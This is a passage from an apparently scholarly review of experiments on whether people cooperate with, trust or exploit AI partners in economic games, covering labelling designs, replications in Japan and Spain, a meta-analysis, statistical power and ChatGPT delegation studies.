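The other evidence comes from *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* (Cogoni, Fiuza and colleagues, 2023), in which 41 men played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a "human", a computer and a roulette wheel. The same program played all three, reciprocating cooperation 67% of the time and defection 90% of the time. Participants cooperated about equally often with the "human" and the computer, but about 40% more often with either than with the roulette wheel. The sample was small and the "human" always came first, but the result suggests that people distinguish between machines according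 to what they imagine is going on inside. Participants in the 2021 experiments might have cooperated even less had they read that the AI's choice was a weighted random draw.

### True, false, hidden and uncertain labels

Researchers who study cooperation with AI have used several ways of describing the counterpart, each with its own weakness.

| Design | What participants learn | What the counterpart is | Main weakness |
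|---|---|---|---|
| True label | It is a person, or it is an AI | What the label states | People and AI may also behave differently |
| False label | It is a person, or it is an AI | Often the same program under both labels | Participants may doubt the label |
| Hidden identity | Nothing | A person or a program | Participants supply their own guess |
| Uncertain identity | It may be either | A person or a program | Choices mix attitudes to both |
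| Wizard of Oz | It is an AI | A person secretly playing the machine | A real person bears treatment meant for a machine |

The case for false labels is that true labels make it hard to separate the effect of the label from the effect of how the counterpart plays. Suppose that 70% of participants cooperate with a person and 45% with a bot, and that both groups know what they face. The label and the bot's behaviour may each explain part of the 25-point gap. If 50% of a third group cooperate with a person they believe to be a bot, then 20 points of the gap come from the label and 5 from the bot's behaviour. Karpus and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the AI human rates of cooperation, which works in a one-shot game. In a repeated game, the counterpart's moves depend on the participant's, so matching average rates is not enough.

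In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot and told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Participants cooperated more with bots presented as people than with actual people. When they knew they were playing a bot, this advantage disappeared, and their reluctance to cooperate did not fade over the rounds. Karpus and colleagues describe the result as a collapse of cooperation, which is a slightly stronger claim than the loss of an advantage. The bots predate language-model agents, so the size of the effect may have changed.

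*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall and colleagues, 2018) showed that a learning algorithm could establish cooperation with people over repeated play. Karpus and colleagues describe the co-player's identity in that research as uncertain, and conclude that the algorithm succeeded only while people had the impression of playing a human. Uncertainty alone cannot establish this. It requires a comparison with people who know they are playing a machine, which Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues made.

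An experimenter can truthfully tell participants that their counterpart may be a person or a program, but the participants' choices are then hard to interpret. A participant who would cooperate with a person 70% of the time and with a machine 40% of the time might cooperate about 55% of the time if they think the two equally likely, but would cooperate almost 70% of the time if they are nearly sure they face a person. The researcher therefore has to ask participants what they believed, preferably before they learn the outcome.

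If researchers say nothing about the counterpart, participants who have come for an experiment with other people will probably assume it is a person. When it is actually a program, this silence is the practice that economists in the survey rated most deceptive, though it looks more innocent than a false label. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person plays the machine, so researchers can study reactions to a machine more capable than any they could build. If the game pays real money, though, a participant who takes everything from the "machine" takes it from a person the researchers have hidden.

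Researchers can also get some of the benefits of scripted partners without lying. In a technique that Nicholas Bardsley proposed in 2000, participants know that only one of the several situations they will face is real, but not which one. They have reason to treat each situation as real, since only the real one determines their pay.

### Gender labels on identical partners

Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, gave participants false labels for their partners. They recruited 402 people in the United Kingdom for a series of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner. After two introductory rounds, participants met eight partners in random order. Each was labelled as a "human" or a "bot", and as male, female, non-binary or without a gender. The researchers told participants that the bots had learned to play by observing people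 and playing one another, and had then been required to identify with a gender. In reality, every partner's moves were drawn at random, with cooperation half the time.

This goes well beyond the wording of the 2021 study, although Karpus worked on both. It also strengthens the design because, with every partner behaving alike on average, differences in how people treated them must come from the labels or from chance.

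| Partner's gender label | Cooperated with a "human" | Cooperated with a "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| No gender | 49.0% | 48.5% |

The partner's gender label made more difference to cooperation than whether the partner was described as a person or a bot. In both cases, participants cooperated most with partners labelled female and least with those labelled male. Overall, they cooperated 50.7% of the time with "humans" and 47.8% with "bots", a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.105). When each gender label was analysed separately, the difference between humans and bots was significant only for female partners (p = 0.038), and it would not be significant after the usual correction for making four comparisons.

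Participants defected about as often against bots as against humans, but their motives differed. Bazazi and colleagues asked them to predict each partner's choice, which helps distinguish exploitation from mistrust. Exploitation accounted for 41.1% of defections against bots and 29.9% of those against humans, or about 21% and 15% of all choices. Defection by people who expected their partner to defect made up about 31% of choices against bots and 35% against humans. People therefore exploited bots more and mistrusted them less, and the two differences partly cancelled out. This pattern agrees with the 2021 finding, even though the overall machine penalty nearly disappeared.

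Bazazi and colleagues suggest that the gender labels raised cooperation by making the bots seem more human. Another possibility is that participants doubted that the partners labelled "human" were human. The researchers recognised that meeting so many partners in quick succession might make participants suspicious, so they added random waits of 1 to 5 seconds between rounds. They considered disbelief a minor concern because they were mainly comparing labels, but disbelief about one label narrows the gap between the two. The introductory rounds had no gender labels, but they always came first, so comparing them with later rounds doesn't cleanly isolate the labels' effect.

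The paper's summary also goes further than its results in claiming that participants distrusted male-labelled AI more than they distrusted men. In the detailed results, defection out of mistrust was most common against partners labelled as male humans. The safer conclusion is that people carried over to bots much the same gender biases they showed toward people.

### Who receives the AI's earnings

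One simple explanation for the 2021 results is that an AI cannot spend money, so exploiting it harms nobody. In most versions of the experiments, participants read only how their own points would be converted into money, so they had to guess what happened to the AI's.

As before, let w be the value that a second player in the trust game places on another person's point, as a fraction of one of their own, and let r be the probability they assign to anyone receiving the AI's points. They share with a person if w is above 3/7, and with an AI if r times w is above 3/7. Someone with w at 0.6 therefore shares with a person, but shares with the AI only if they think it at least 71% likely that somebody gets the money. This participant may have no prejudice against machines, but their behavior would still look like algorithm exploitation.

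The 2020 experiments, in which the AI's earnings went to an unnamed institution, do not settle the matter, because many people who would hesitate to take $1.40 from a stranger would readily take it from a university or company.

In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (2023), Alicia von Schenk, Victor Klockmann and Nils Köbis found that earlier studies differed widely in where the machine's earnings went and in what participants learned about this. They then varied this information in an online experiment. People were considerably more generous to a machine, and more willing to return its favours, when they knew that a human would receive its earnings than when they knew that no human would. When the instructions did not say who would receive the earnings, people showed only weak concern for the machine. Omitting this information is therefore a poor neutral option, because people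 then behave much closer to how they do when they know that no human will benefit.

The original machine penalty is a reasonable measure of how people treat a machine that represents no one in particular, but it probably overstates how differently they treat a machine acting on somebody's behalf. A Spanish laboratory study supports this, as it found no penalty in one-shot games when a person received the machine's earnings.

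One result seems to conflict with this and might suggest that the destination of the money is unimportant. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* (Binder, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) compared participants who believed their co-players were real with participants who knew their co-players were fictitious but had agreed to treat them as real. The groups differed on only one of seven measures of behavior. Participants who believed their co-players were real would accept offers that were lower by about 4% of the sum being divided.

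The comparison is too weak to support that. The table of study characteristics lists only 249 of the 1,843 players in deceptive studies, although the description of the procedure classifies half of the studies as deceptive. The estimates are also imprecise. The confidence interval for deceived players' odds of sharing anything in the dictator game runs from 0.28 to 1.42 times the odds for players who knew the truth. Asking people to act as if the others were real also encourages them to ignore the consideration that von Schenk and colleagues varied.

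### What to tell participants, and everyone else

The 2021 instructions could easily be made truthful. Participants could be told that they will play a computer program, that it cooperates about as often as people did in the same game, and that its earnings will go to a named charity, a later participant or nobody. Participants who play a person should also be told how often people cooperated, so that both groups know the same odds. If both groups then expect the same rate of cooperation, any remaining gap between them would be easier to attribute to exploitation than to mistrust. Telling both groups that the game starts after a short pause would make a simulated wait unnecessary. The comprehension test should include a question about who gets the AI's money.

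People might respond differently to a program that copies frequencies than to an AI that works out what to do, which is a reason to use such an AI rather than tell participants that the program is one. Researchers can now give a language model the payoff table and let it choose, so the statement that the software makes its own choices is much easier to defend. Deception might still be justified for a system that nobody can build yet, if researchers debrief participants and explain why it was necessary.

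Outside the laboratory, people are not debriefed after dealing with an AI that passed as human. Karpus and colleagues ask whether it could be legitimate to let AI pass as human, online or over the phone, to make people more cooperative. They warn that this may backfire, because people who cannot tell whether they are dealing with a human may start to treat humans as they treat machines.

In the trust game, second players shared with 75% of the humans who trusted them and 34% of the AIs that did. As a rough calculation, suppose that half of all counterparts are AIs, nobody can tell which, and people adjust in proportion to the odds. Second players would then share with humans and AIs alike about 55% of the time. Concealment would raise sharing with AIs by about 20 percentage points and lower sharing with humans by about the same amount, leaving the total unchanged. It raises the total only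 while people underestimate how many of their counterparts are AIs, and they are likely to revise that estimate as AI systems spread.

Without disclosure, people also lose the chance to decide what they owe the other party. Someone may reasonably be patient with a nervous new employee and brisk with a program. They may also want to know whether a program is acting for a small shop or a large company before bargaining hard. If they aren't told, they may be patient with the program and curt with the employee.

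## Replications and pooled results

A replication is a new study that tests an earlier result. A direct replication follows the original procedure as closely as possible, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different procedure. A failed direct replication casts more doubt on the original result than a failed conceptual one, which may be due to the change of procedure. But a successful conceptual replication is better evidence that the idea holds beyond one set of instructions.

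It can be hard to say whether a study is a replication. According to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), which reports on a project that retested claims from 164 papers, this depends on what one takes the original claim to be. Suppose a 2009 study of American political behaviour used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president or, in another country, the national leader. Research on algorithm exploitation has the same problem. The title of the 2021 paper makes a claim about humans, so running the same games in Japan tests it directly. If the claim is taken to be about American online workers, the Japanese study is a test of external validity.

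### The same games in Japan

Karpus and colleagues recruited 600 people through the online labour market Yahoo! Crowdsourcing between June and August 2021; 397 played the trust game and 203 the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers translated the American instructions into Japanese, checked key passages by translating them back into English with Google Translate, and corrected the Japanese where the meaning had shifted. The AI again matched human rates of cooperation, this time those of the Japanese participants.

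Karpus and colleagues had mixed evidence from research on attitudes to robots. In one study, more people in Japan than in the United States believed that robots can feel emotions. But a review of 50 studies concluded that people in Japan and Korea see robots less positively than people in Western countries do, possibly because they have more experience with robots and more realistic expectations of them. The researchers registered the prediction that Japanese participants would also exploit the AI, and thought they might do so less than Americans.

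| Game and role | Japan: cooperated with a person | Japan: cooperated with the AI | US: cooperated with a person | US: cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Second players account for most of the difference between the countries. In Japan, 56% of second players whom the AI had trusted shared the points, compared with 34% in the United States (p = 0.006). The Japanese second players shared with a person 10 percentage points more often than with the AI, but this gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.109, on the one-tailed test the group also used in 2021).

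Japanese second players were also a little more sceptical of the AI than American ones. Before learning what the first player had done, 82% of the Japanese players predicted that a person would trust them and 70% that the AI would, compared with 79% and 83% of the Americans. As in the American games, though, second players chose knowing that the first player had cooperated.

The emotional ratings differed more sharply. Participants who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 out of 6 on average in Japan, against 0.7 in the United States. The Japanese participants also reported more anger and disappointment, but still rated their happiness at 5.1, against 5.7 for the Americans. In Japan, people felt much the same after exploiting an AI as after exploiting a person.

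As in the American data, these averages leave out everyone whose conscience stopped them from exploiting their partner, but here the omission strengthens the researchers' case. A smaller share of Japanese second players exploited the AI, so the Japanese average probably left out more of the most scrupulous people. That should have lowered the group's average guilt, yet it was still higher than the American average. The researchers also checked whether Japanese participants avoid the ends of rating scales, and found that they used the extremes as readily as Americans did when both players had cooperated.

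Participants rated their feelings after they had chosen, so the study can't establish whether guilt restrained anyone. Karpus and colleagues treat the link as a correlation and list several possible sources for it. People in Japan may be more inclined to believe that robots have feelings, may worry about their reputation even in front of a machine, or may be more likely to imagine a person who stands to gain or lose from the AI's performance. The last possibility is the easiest to test, since the researchers could ask participants who they thought would get the AI's points.

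### How different the two countries are

The summary of the 2025 paper overstates the result by calling algorithm exploitation "absent in Japan". The odds that a Japanese second player shared with the AI were 0.65 times the odds of sharing with a person, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33 to 1.28. If 66% share with a person, that interval corresponds to 39% to 71% sharing with the AI, so the true difference in Japan could be anything from a 27-point gap in favor of people to a slight preference for the AI.

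Karpus and colleagues acknowledge that the study had low power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. They put it at 23% for an effect of the size they observed in the two games combined. This figure adds no information to the p-value it comes from, because the method gives 23% for any study with the same test statistic. With about 70 second players in each group who had a choice to make, the researchers would almost certainly have detected a gap as large as the American one, and they had about a 75% chance of detecting a gap half as large.

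A significant result in one country and a non-significant result in another do not show that the countries differ. That requires testing the difference between the two countries' gaps. Karpus and colleagues did this for the trust game and found that the odds ratio for Japanese second players was 3.9 times the American one, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 10.6. The estimate rose to 4.4 when they adjusted for gender, age, religiosity and experience with economics. The interval is wide, but it excludes 1, the value that would mean no difference between the countries.

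The American and Japanese gaps are not clearly different in the prisoner's dilemma. The American gap was about 13 points, and the Japanese gap was about 1 point in the other direction. The difference is 14 points, with a roughly calculated 95% confidence interval of −5 to 34. The researchers' own test, which included only people who expected their counterpart to cooperate, also found no significant difference between the countries (p = 0.334). The Japanese study's evidence for a difference between countries therefore comes mainly from one role in one game.

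The comparison also confounds country with marketplace and year, and no statistical test can separate them. The American data came from Mechanical Turk in the spring of 2019, and the Japanese data came from a different marketplace in the summer of 2021, after more than a year of the pandemic. Karpus and colleagues suggested that the pandemic made Americans more cooperative in the chicken game in 2020. If so, some of the Japanese participants' cooperation with the AI may be due to the year rather than the country. However, American second players still exploited the AI in the 2020 version of the trust game, so the effect persisted there a year later, after the pandemic had begun.

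The two marketplaces may also supply different kinds of people. In Japan, about 19% of those who logged in failed the comprehension test, compared with 32% in the first four American experiments. The Japanese sample had a mean age of 45 and was 69% male. Karpus and colleagues describe the two samples as largely similar demographically, but groups of the same age and sex can still differ in how long they have done paid tasks, how much they need the money and how much they trust researchers. Recruiting in both countries in the same month, through a company that operates in each, would resolve some of this uncertainty.

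### A Spanish laboratory

Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues, economists at the Universitat Jaume I in Castellón, ran a conceptual replication. They moved the experiment to a laboratory, used one-shot and repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and had the artificial agent play on behalf of a person. They also measured participants' beliefs, emotions and personal characteristics. None of them had worked on the 2021 study, whereas Karpus worked on both the Japanese study and the British experiment with gender labels.

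Participants were as likely to cooperate with the artificial agent as with another participant in the one-shot games, but less likely to in the repeated games. When the researchers combined choices with beliefs, they found that defecting while expecting the partner to cooperate was more common against artificial agents, even though a human stood to gain from the agent's earnings.

People can cooperate with AI as often as they do with other people and still be more willing to exploit it. Suppose that half of those who face a person expect cooperation, and that 70% of these optimists and 20% of the pessimists cooperate. The overall rate is 45%. Now suppose that 65% of those who face an AI expect cooperation, but only 58% of these optimists cooperate, while the pessimists' rate stays at 20%. The overall rate is again about 45%, because the larger share of optimists offsets their lower rate of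 cooperation. Bazazi and colleagues reported a pattern of this kind in their British experiment, where participants exploited bots more and mistrusted them less.

A prisoner's dilemma experiment that finds no difference in overall cooperation with human and AI partners is poor evidence against algorithm exploitation unless the experimenter also recorded what participants expected their partner to do.

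Von Schenk and colleagues found that people reciprocate more with machines whose earnings go to a human than with machines that have no human beneficiary. The Spanish researchers compared a machine that had a beneficiary with a human partner, so their finding that people exploit such a machine need not conflict with this. A beneficiary may narrow the gap between how people treat machines and humans without closing it. The one-shot result could reflect that narrowing, though the laboratory setting or the different population could also explain it.

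Karpus and colleagues cite another British study, by Upadhyaya and Galizzi, as evidence that people in the United Kingdom exploit cooperative machines. Results from Western countries are therefore fairly consistent in direction for exploitation specifically, but much less so for cooperation as a whole.

### Pooling many studies

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) screened 11,456 records for their meta-analysis, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, which combines the results of many studies into an average. They found 162 studies in which people dealt one-to-one with either a human or an artificial agent under matched conditions, and could use 146 of them. These were published between 2003 and 2024 and had an average of about 164 participants each. The agents included robots, virtual characters, chatbots and simple programs.

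To compare studies that used different scales, Zhou and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the average response to agents minus the average response to people, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary:

g = J × (mean with agents − mean with people) / standard deviation

J is a correction for small samples, roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants. With 164 people, it changes g by less than half a percent. If participants give a person $4.00 on average and a machine $2.70, and the standard deviation is $2.00, then g is −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

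The last column of the table converts g into the percentage of people who would show a behaviour toward an AI partner if half of people showed it toward a human partner. The conversion uses a standard approximation, in which g multiplied by 1.81 gives the logarithm of the odds ratio.

| Response | g | 95% confidence interval | Studies | 50% toward a person becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 | 24% |
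| Moral engagement | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 | 34% |
| Behavioural trust | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 | 49% |
| Stated trust | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 | 45% |
| Strategic economic behaviour | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 | 46% |

Prosocial behaviour here means voluntary acts that benefit the other party, such as sharing money in a dictator game. Moral engagement covers moral acts and intentions, and feelings of guilt. Behavioural trust means accepting a risk that depends on the partner. Strategic economic behaviour covers choices in economic games where each player must consider the other's move.

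In the pooled results, people take about as much risk with agents as with humans, but they are less generous to agents and less troubled about how they treat them. This resembles the American trust game, where first players trusted the AI as much as a person and second players repaid it less. However, the pooled effect on prosocial behaviour is smaller than the American effect. The gap among American second players is a g of about −1.0, compared with about −0.2 among Japanese second players.

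Two features of the analysis limit how much support the agreement provides. First, Zhou and colleagues have no separate category for repaying a kindness. A dictator game has no first move to repay, so the prosocial result is evidence about generosity in general and supports the claim about reciprocity only indirectly. Second, the two categories with clear differences, prosocial behaviour and moral engagement, contain the fewest studies of the five. The researchers checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, only in categories with at least ten studies. They found little sign of bias in the larger categories but could not run the check for these two, where it matters most.

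The average for behavioural trust also hides some disagreement between studies. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 61% of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. People probably trust agents more than humans in some settings and less in others, and these differences average out to about zero. The corresponding share is 22% for prosocial behaviour and zero for moral engagement, which means that the lower generosity toward agents was fairly uniform across the available studies.

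The economist Christoph March earlier reviewed 90 experiments with computer players and concluded that people act more selfishly and more rationally against computers and can often exploit them. The selfishness fits the prosocial result. The greater rationality is harder to interpret, because a rational player cooperates in some games and defects in others.

### How an average can hide an effect

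A category such as strategic economic behaviour can combine games like chicken and the stag hunt, in which the same opinion of an AI leads to opposite choices. If the effect size g is −0.3 in one experiment and +0.3 in the other, the average is zero, and a reader would conclude that labelling a partner as human or AI makes no difference.

In the Japanese trust game, first players cooperated more often with the AI than with a person, by 11 percentage points, and second players cooperated less often, by 10. When both roles are pooled, these differences nearly cancel, and about 67% of choices were cooperative with a person and about 69% with the AI. In the American trust game, the pooled rates are 75% with a person and 59% with the AI, a gap of 16 points, although the gap in one role was about 41 points.

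If large positive and negative effects had cancelled out to produce the small average for strategic behaviour, the individual results would be widely scattered. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 32% of the variation in this category reflects real differences between studies, and the test for such differences was not significant (p = 0.084). This is evidence against large opposing effects. However, with 13 studies the test can miss moderate opposing effects, and it cannot detect cancellation within a single study, as in the Japanese trust game or the British prisoner's dilemma.

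Meta-analysts could avoid much of the problem by sorting results by the choice a player faces instead of by the name of the game. Decisions about whether to rely on a counterpart would go in one group, and decisions about how to treat a counterpart who has already cooperated would go in another. Researchers would have to report each role separately in the original papers and publish what participants expected.

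### Imagined and real encounters

In some studies in the meta-analysis, participants only read a short description (a vignette) and said how they would respond to the person or machine in it. Zhou and colleagues compared these with studies in which participants interacted with a partner in real time, or believed they did.

Participants rated a machine much lower than a human in the same position when they imagined dealing with it, but not when they actually did. For responsibility, meaning how much credit or blame participants gave the partner, g was −0.63 in nine vignette studies and −0.19 in three real-time studies, which was not significantly different from zero. For qualities such as rapport and empathy, g was −0.71 in five vignette studies and +0.08 in twelve real-time studies.

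The comparison cannot separate the effect of imagining an interaction from that of experiencing one, because every vignette study of responsibility took place online and every real-time study took place in a laboratory. The results also concern judgements about the partner, and the researchers made no such comparison for cooperation. The results are a reason for caution about surveys that ask people how they would treat a robot. A one-shot online game avoids part of the difficulty by paying people for what they do. But a participant who reads that the counterpart is an AI, clicks on a star and learns the outcome has experienced little more of a machine than someone reading a vignette.

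Participants were also more satisfied with agents than with humans in contests (g = +0.49, six studies), but not in cooperative interactions. This agrees with the emotional ratings from the American games, in which people who came out ahead of an AI felt less bad about it than those who came out ahead of a person.

Zhou and colleagues ran the search for their meta-analysis in February 2024, a cut-off that matters more every year. None of the generative AI studies they found met their criteria, and they describe their results as a benchmark for the period before such systems. Most of the included studies involved a single encounter, and most participants came from Western countries, with some from East Asia.

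### What a sample of 100 can detect

Many of these experiments had about 100 people in each group. The following calculation shows how large a difference between groups has to be for a study of that size to detect it.

If about half of people cooperate, the cooperation rates of two groups of 100 will differ by chance even when there is no real difference between the groups. The standard deviation of that chance difference is √(0.5 × 0.5 × 2/100), or about 7.1 percentage points. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a gap is significant when it exceeds 1.96 times this amount, or 13.9 points. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap has to be 2.8 times 7.1, or about 20 points.

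| True gap in cooperation | Chance of detecting it with 100 people per group | People per group needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 11% | about 1,570 |
| 10 points | 29% | about 390 |
| 15 points | 56% | about 175 |
| 20 points | 81% | about 100 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many people. Gaps are also harder to detect in games where some participants never get to choose. With 75 second players in each group, as in the American trust game, the gap has to be about 23 points to be detected reliably. With about 50 first players in each group, as at the final move of the Reciprocity game, it has to be 28 points. The gap there was 21 points, and even if that is the true gap, an identical experiment would miss it almost half the time.

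Low power also inflates the effects that reach significance. If the true gap is 10 points and the groups have 100 people each, a result is significant only when chance pushes the observed gap above 13.9 points. Every significant study would therefore overstate the gap, reporting about 18 points on average. Someone who read only those studies would think the effect was nearly twice as large as it is, and would plan a replication that was too small.

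Detecting differences between countries takes still larger samples, because the researcher is comparing one uncertain gap with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a 13-point gap in one country is absent in another, a study would need about 460 people in each of four groups, or more than 1,800 in total. The two prisoner's dilemma experiments in the United States and Japan had 404 participants between them, so they would probably have failed to show a difference between the countries even if one exists.

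A study with many participants can still have low statistical power. Bigoni (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction in the Centipede Game*, registered a plan to recruit 1,360 people through the platform Prolific. In a centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the larger share, or pass and let the total grow. Participants were to submit strategies on five successive days, against other people or an algorithm. Because participants in the same group influence one another, the main analysis treats each group as a single observation, and each of the six versions of the experiment has 17 groups. The registration gives an 81% chance of detecting a difference between two versions, assuming the difference is large by the usual conventions.

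### How often online experiments replicate

Replications of other online experiments give some idea of what to expect from the 2021 results. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) started with 41 social science experiments run on Mechanical Turk and published in *PNAS* between 2015 and 2018. They asked 162 social scientists to bet on which results would replicate, then repeated the 12 experiments the market rated most likely to replicate, the 12 it rated least likely, and two drawn at random from the rest. They preregistered each replication and used the same platform and entry rules as the originals. Their samples averaged 1,018 people, about three and a half times the original size.

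Of the 26 experiments, 14 (54%) produced a significant result in the same direction as the original. The effects averaged 45% of the original size. Even among the 14 that replicated, they were only about 70% as large, as one would expect if chance had inflated many of the published figures. The scientists' bets helped predict which experiments would replicate, since 10 of the 12 favourites did and only 4 of the 12 outsiders.

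If the American gaps shrank to 45% of their original size, the gap among second players in the trust game would fall from about 41 points to about 19, and a study with a little over 100 second players in each group would usually still detect it. The gap in the prisoner's dilemma would fall from 13 points to 6, and a study would need about 1,100 people in each group to detect it as reliably. This is only a rough guide, because the market deliberately picked the strongest and weakest candidates, and none for any connection to AI. Still, it suggests that the second-player result is more likely to replicate than the prisoner's dilemma result.

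*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* covered more fields and found a similar rate. It retested 274 claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018, and 49% of the papers replicated by the usual standard of a significant result in the same direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The replication rate ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions of success.

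Whether the Japanese trust game counts as a successful replication also depends on the definition used. Japanese second players cooperated less with the AI than with a person, as Americans had, but the gap was not significant, so by the usual standard the replication failed. It also failed by a second standard, because the Japanese odds ratio of 0.65 lies outside the American confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.34. But combining the two studies, weighted by precision, gives an odds ratio of about 0.35, which is clearly significant, so by that standard the replication succeeded. The combined figure describes neither country well, since it averages a large effect and a small one.

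Replication also depends on researchers sharing their data and materials. Collins (2025), in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, describes reading hundreds of experimental papers while working on the use of AI in financial decisions. Fewer than 10% had their data openly available in a repository. About a fifth of the authors Collins contacted sent their materials within a day, most of them from economics, management and business schools. Most of the others did not reply. Collins recommends that readers change their minds only slightly in response to a striking new result until independent researchers have confirmed it in registered studies.

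Collins offers one practitioner's impressions, which concern research on how people make decisions with AI advice more than economic games. Collins mainly worries that many experiments use custom software that nobody else can rebuild cheaply. A trust game needs only a page of instructions, a payoff table and a random number generator, so anyone with a modest budget can repeat it. Karpus and colleagues have posted the American and Japanese data on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, and Zhou and colleagues have posted their effect sizes and code there.

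Zhou and colleagues wrote to authors for missing statistics but still had to exclude 25 articles from their main meta-analysis because the published figures were incomplete or unsuitable. They could estimate at least some effects from 16 of these articles, and adding the estimates did not change their main conclusions.

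## Repeated games and games against language models

The AI in the 2021 experiments met each participant once and drew its choice from preset probabilities. Participants could not talk to it, and it had no memory of them. It could not punish anyone who took advantage of it, and nobody a participant met later would learn what they had done. Communication, memory, punishment and reputation all matter when people play each other. Talking lets two players agree on a plan and make promises. Memory lets a player repay good or bad treatment, and reputation lets strangers do the same. Punishment lets a player spend their own money to make a defector poorer.

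A short script can remember and punish, but it cannot discuss the game. Large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, can read and reply to whatever a participant types. Researchers have run games in which such a model chooses, talks or does both. They have also run group games in which people can reward and punish partners they believe are machines.

### ChatGPT as a stand-in for another player

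Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied what happens when a language model makes a decision for someone. They recruited 2,905 participants online in the United Kingdom for their main experiment. In every pair, ChatGPT supported one player and might choose on that player's behalf. The player kept the earnings either way, so exploiting ChatGPT always cost a person money.

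The researchers gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT the same instructions as the participants and recorded its choices in advance, so it could not react to anyone. Participants saw no results between games. They played a trust game, a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, a coordination game and an ultimatum game. In the coordination game, both players pick one of five planets and earn more if they pick the same one. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 10 units of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other player refuses, both get nothing.

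Some participants knew that a random draw gave ChatGPT the decision half the time. Others knew that the supported player could choose whether to delegate the decision to ChatGPT. In both cases, the unsupported player made two choices in each game, one in case the other player decided and one in case ChatGPT did. In a further condition, the supported player could delegate secretly, so the unsupported player made a single choice without knowing whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding.

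| Decision | Toward a person | Toward ChatGPT | 2021 study: toward a person | 2021 study: toward the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player trusts | 74% | 62% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | returns 2.55 of 6 | returns 2.35 of 6 | 75% share | 34% share |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperates | 56% | 49% | 49% | 36% |
| Stag hunt, cooperates | 76% | 70% | 86% | 80% |
| Coordination, picks the most popular planet | 69% | 60% | | |
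| Ultimatum, offer out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 | | |
| Ultimatum, lowest offer accepted | 4.12 | 4.17 | | |

The figures for ChatGPT combine cases where it randomly took over a player's decisions with cases where the player openly delegated to it. Participants treated ChatGPT somewhat worse than a person in every game. The differences were statistically significant, partly because 1,936 people each made choices for both a person and ChatGPT. In the ultimatum game, the only bargaining game of the five, they offered ChatGPT about 6% less than a person and demanded very slightly more from it.

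This caution was justified for first players in the trust game, because ChatGPT tended to return little as the second player. But ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Participants who defected in the stag hunt because they doubted it would cooperate therefore earned less than they would have by cooperating. They couldn't find this out because they never saw its choices.

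When participants did not know whether ChatGPT had taken over, they acted as if they were dealing with a person. Dvorak and colleagues combine all seven decisions into an index of how far a participant's choices raised the players' earnings. The index was 0.69 toward people, 0.65 toward ChatGPT and 0.71 toward an unknown partner. Supported players in the undisclosed condition delegated 41% of their decisions, and participants said they expected others to delegate. If participants had adjusted in proportion to the chance of facing ChatGPT, the index would have been about 0.67. The earlier estimate of what happens when AI passes as human assumed such an adjustment, but this result suggests that people may adjust slowly or not at all.

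The two kinds of condition also differ in how many choices participants made. People asked to make one choice toward a person and another toward ChatGPT will naturally wonder whether the choices should differ. Participants in the undisclosed condition had no such prompt. Part of the negative effect of disclosure in this experiment may therefore come from being asked twice, which would not happen when a person meets an AI in ordinary life.

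Supported players delegated a little less, 38% of the time, when the other player would know. Dvorak and colleagues suggest that they expected the other player to react less favorably. Delegation was hard to detect from choices alone. When 647 other people saw pairs of choices, one from a human and one from ChatGPT, they did no better than guessing which was which, except in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time. Written reasons let raters identify ChatGPT in every game except coordination, because its explanations were more technical than people's.

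### Why one study found mistrust and the other did not

Participants in the 2021 study did not expect worse of the AI or trust it less, whereas participants in Dvorak and colleagues' study rated AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than humans, and trusted it less. The results for first players do conflict, because the American figures are compatible with anything from about 9 points less trust in the AI to 15 points more, and the British figure of 12 points less is outside that range.

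Both stag hunt studies found that cooperation was 6 points lower with the AI, but only the British experiment was large enough for that gap to be statistically significant.

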